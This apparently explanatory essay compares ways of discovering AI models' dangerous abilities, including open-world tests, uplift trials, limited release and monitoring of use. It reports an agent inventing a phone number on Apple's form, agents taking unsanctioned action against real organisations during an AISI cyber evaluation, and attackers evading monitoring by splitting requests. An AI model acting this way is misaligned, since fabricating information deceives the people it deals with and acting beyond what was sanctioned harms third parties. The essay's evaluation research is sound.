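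The researchers learned more from the agent's logs than from its success. When the agent reached the phone number field on Apple's form, it made up a number. While waiting for the review, it began, without being asked, to hand the status checks to helper agents and keep shorter notes, which cut its running cost from $35 to $3 an hour. A test that recorded only whether the app was published would have missed both behaviors.

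This kind of test works well for finding missing combinations, because the job requires many skills at once. It also reduces under-elicitation, because people can help the agent past obstacles such as a crashed program. It is less useful for finding a missing dimension, because someone has to choose the job. Kapoor and colleagues chose app publishing because they could already imagine agents flooding the app store with spam.

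Open-world tests are too expensive to repeat often. The app cost about $1,000, nearly all of it spent on checking whether Apple had replied, and an earlier experiment in which Claude agents wrote a C compiler cost about $20,000. A single success shows that the model can do the job but not how often it would succeed. The logs of a long run can reach hundreds of millions of tokens, so evaluators may overlook something important even with automated help.

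Kapoor and colleagues want developers to give outside testers pre-release access and legal protection for probing the models. They argue that outsiders frequently find what internal teams working from known threat models miss. This is plausible because outsiders bring different habits and interests, but Kapoor and colleagues don't say how often it happens.

Realistic tests can also hurt people who have nothing to do with them. In July 2026, Britain's AISI was running a cyber evaluation in which agents had internet access, as a real attacker would. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran one challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the research systems and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

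AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, then announced on October 1 that it could resume most of its evaluation activity (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). By then it had tightened control over internet access, started monitoring evaluations as they run, and reassessed how it designs them. Such controls make some loss of realism hard to avoid. For instance, if an agent can't contact anyone outside the test, evaluators can't find out whether it would have tricked a stranger into helping.

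### Measuring how much a model helps people

Red-teaming usually stops when the model produces something harmful. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises this practice because it doesn't show whether anyone could use the output. Researchers can test that more directly with an uplift trial, in which they give some participants the model and others only ordinary resources such as the internet, then compare how well the two groups do on the same task.

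Such a trial can reveal a missing combination in which people supply part of the ability. For example, a participant may have laboratory skills that the model lacks and get the knowledge she needs from it. The trial can also reveal under-elicitation if participants find better ways to use the model than its testers did. But researchers usually fix the task in advance, so they will discover an unexpected use only if they leave participants some freedom and record what the participants do.

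Small trials often miss real effects. The trial of laboratory work that CSIS described had 153 participants and found no significant benefit from AI. If researchers split 153 people equally into two groups, and 10% succeed without the model, the model would have to raise the success rate to about 27% for the trial to have an 80% chance of finding a significant effect. Detecting an increase to 20% equally reliably would take about 200 people in each group. A trial of this size could therefore easily miss the effect of a model that doubled the number of people able to do something dangerous.

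Song and colleagues compare field tests of AI to clinical trials of drugs, which begin with small, controlled groups and gradually expand to find side effects. An AI developer could expand its trials in the same way, but a drug company usually has years to do this.

### What users find after release

Some developers release a model to selected users first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview and OpenAI did with the strongest hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra. These users try the model on their own problems, which are more varied than a test suite, and can report what they find while the developer can still change its plans. Limited release also gives defenders a head start, even if they find no new abilities.

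A release to selected users will often miss rare discoveries, though. Suppose that in any month one user in 10,000 would discover a particular new use. A group of 1,000 selected users has about a 10% chance of finding it in the first month, while among a million users about 100 would find it. Selected users also differ from the public, because developers choose them for being trustworthy. A group of security companies, for example, will find many software flaws but perhaps nothing about biology.

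After releasing a model widely, developers can use automatic filters and human investigators to look for harmful patterns in records of its use. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* describes two cases that Anthropic's investigators uncovered in 2025. In the first, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and demand ransoms of up to $500,000. In the second, a Chinese state-sponsored group ran a spying campaign in which AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work on its own.

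Hacking was already on developers' lists by then, so these cases did not reveal a missing dimension, but they showed how much a real attacker could get done by combining the model's skills, which separate tests are worst at measuring. Investigators learned this only after people had used the model to attack real organisations. Monitoring can also miss an attacker who splits a harmful project into requests that each look innocent, a possibility that Song and colleagues note. The attacker might also send the requests to different companies.

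Medical researchers have measured how much outsiders discover after a drug's release. Harold DeMonaco, Ayfer Ali and Eric von Hippel (2006), in *The Major Role of Clinicians in the Discovery of Off-Label Drug Therapies*, followed 29 new drugs that US regulators approved in 1998. They found 143 new uses in the medical literature over the next five years, about one per drug per year. They traced who had thought of each use first and found that practising clinicians had discovered 82 of them (57%) without the involvement of drug companies or university researchers.

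The drug companies had studied these drugs for years and had a financial reason to find more uses, but doctors treating individual patients found most of the new ones. This suggests that even a careful AI developer should expect users to discover many abilities it missed.

The exact share probably doesn't carry over to AI. Drug companies mostly test a drug against the disease they developed it for, whereas AI evaluators deliberately test for many things. A report of a new use does not prove that the drug works for it. Some of the uses may also have been predictable, since the study measured who found them, not whether an expert with a list could have predicted them. Finally, criminals who discover a new use for an AI system have good reason not to publish it, unlike doctors who discover a new use for a drug.

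Late discovery is most useful while the developer runs the model on its own computers. The company can then block the dangerous use, watch for further attempts or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, anyone can keep a copy, remove its safeguards and run it where nobody is monitoring. Defenders might still use a discovery to patch a program or screen orders for a dangerous chemical, but they can't take the ability away from people who already have the model. A developer who plans to publish the weights could first offer the model only through its own servers for a few months, giving users time to find new uses while the developer can still decide not to publish.

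### Comparing the methods

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Example of a find | Failure it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated discovery | Two models and a few trivial tasks | Thousands of short tasks with scores | GPT-4o could solve a new riddle with 17 clues | Missing dimension |
| Expert exploration | Specialists with time and access | Reports of what they got the model to do | Mythos Preview could improve an attack on weakened AES | Missing dimension; under-elicitation |
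| Open-world tests | One long, realistic job and a large budget | A result and a detailed log | An agent could publish an app with little help | Missing combination; under-elicitation |
| Uplift trials | People with and without the model | The difference in how well they do | Non-experts wrote better protocols for recovering a virus | Missing combination; under-elicitation |
| Limited release | Selected users with their own problems | Reports before wider access | Partners could start finding and fixing software flaws | Missing dimension or combination, if users look there |
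| Monitoring of use | Records of what people do with the model | Evidence of misuse | A criminal extorted 17 organisations in a month | Any of the three, but after release |

The examples don't show which method is best, because researchers tried the methods on different models and nobody knows how many abilities each method missed. Software testers estimate how much their tests miss through mutation analysis, in which they plant faults in a program and count how many the tests detect. *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (2026) adapts the idea to AI agents by changing an agent's configuration and checking whether a fixed set of tests detects the change.

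Evaluators could do the same with abilities. One team would secretly train an unusual but harmless skill into each of several copies of a model, and other teams would search the copies without knowing what to look for. If a method found all ten planted skills, we could be 95% confident that it finds at least 74% of skills like those. Planted skills may be easier to find than natural ones, since a developer creates them all at once for a single purpose. But a method that missed most of them would be a poor basis for declaring a model safe.
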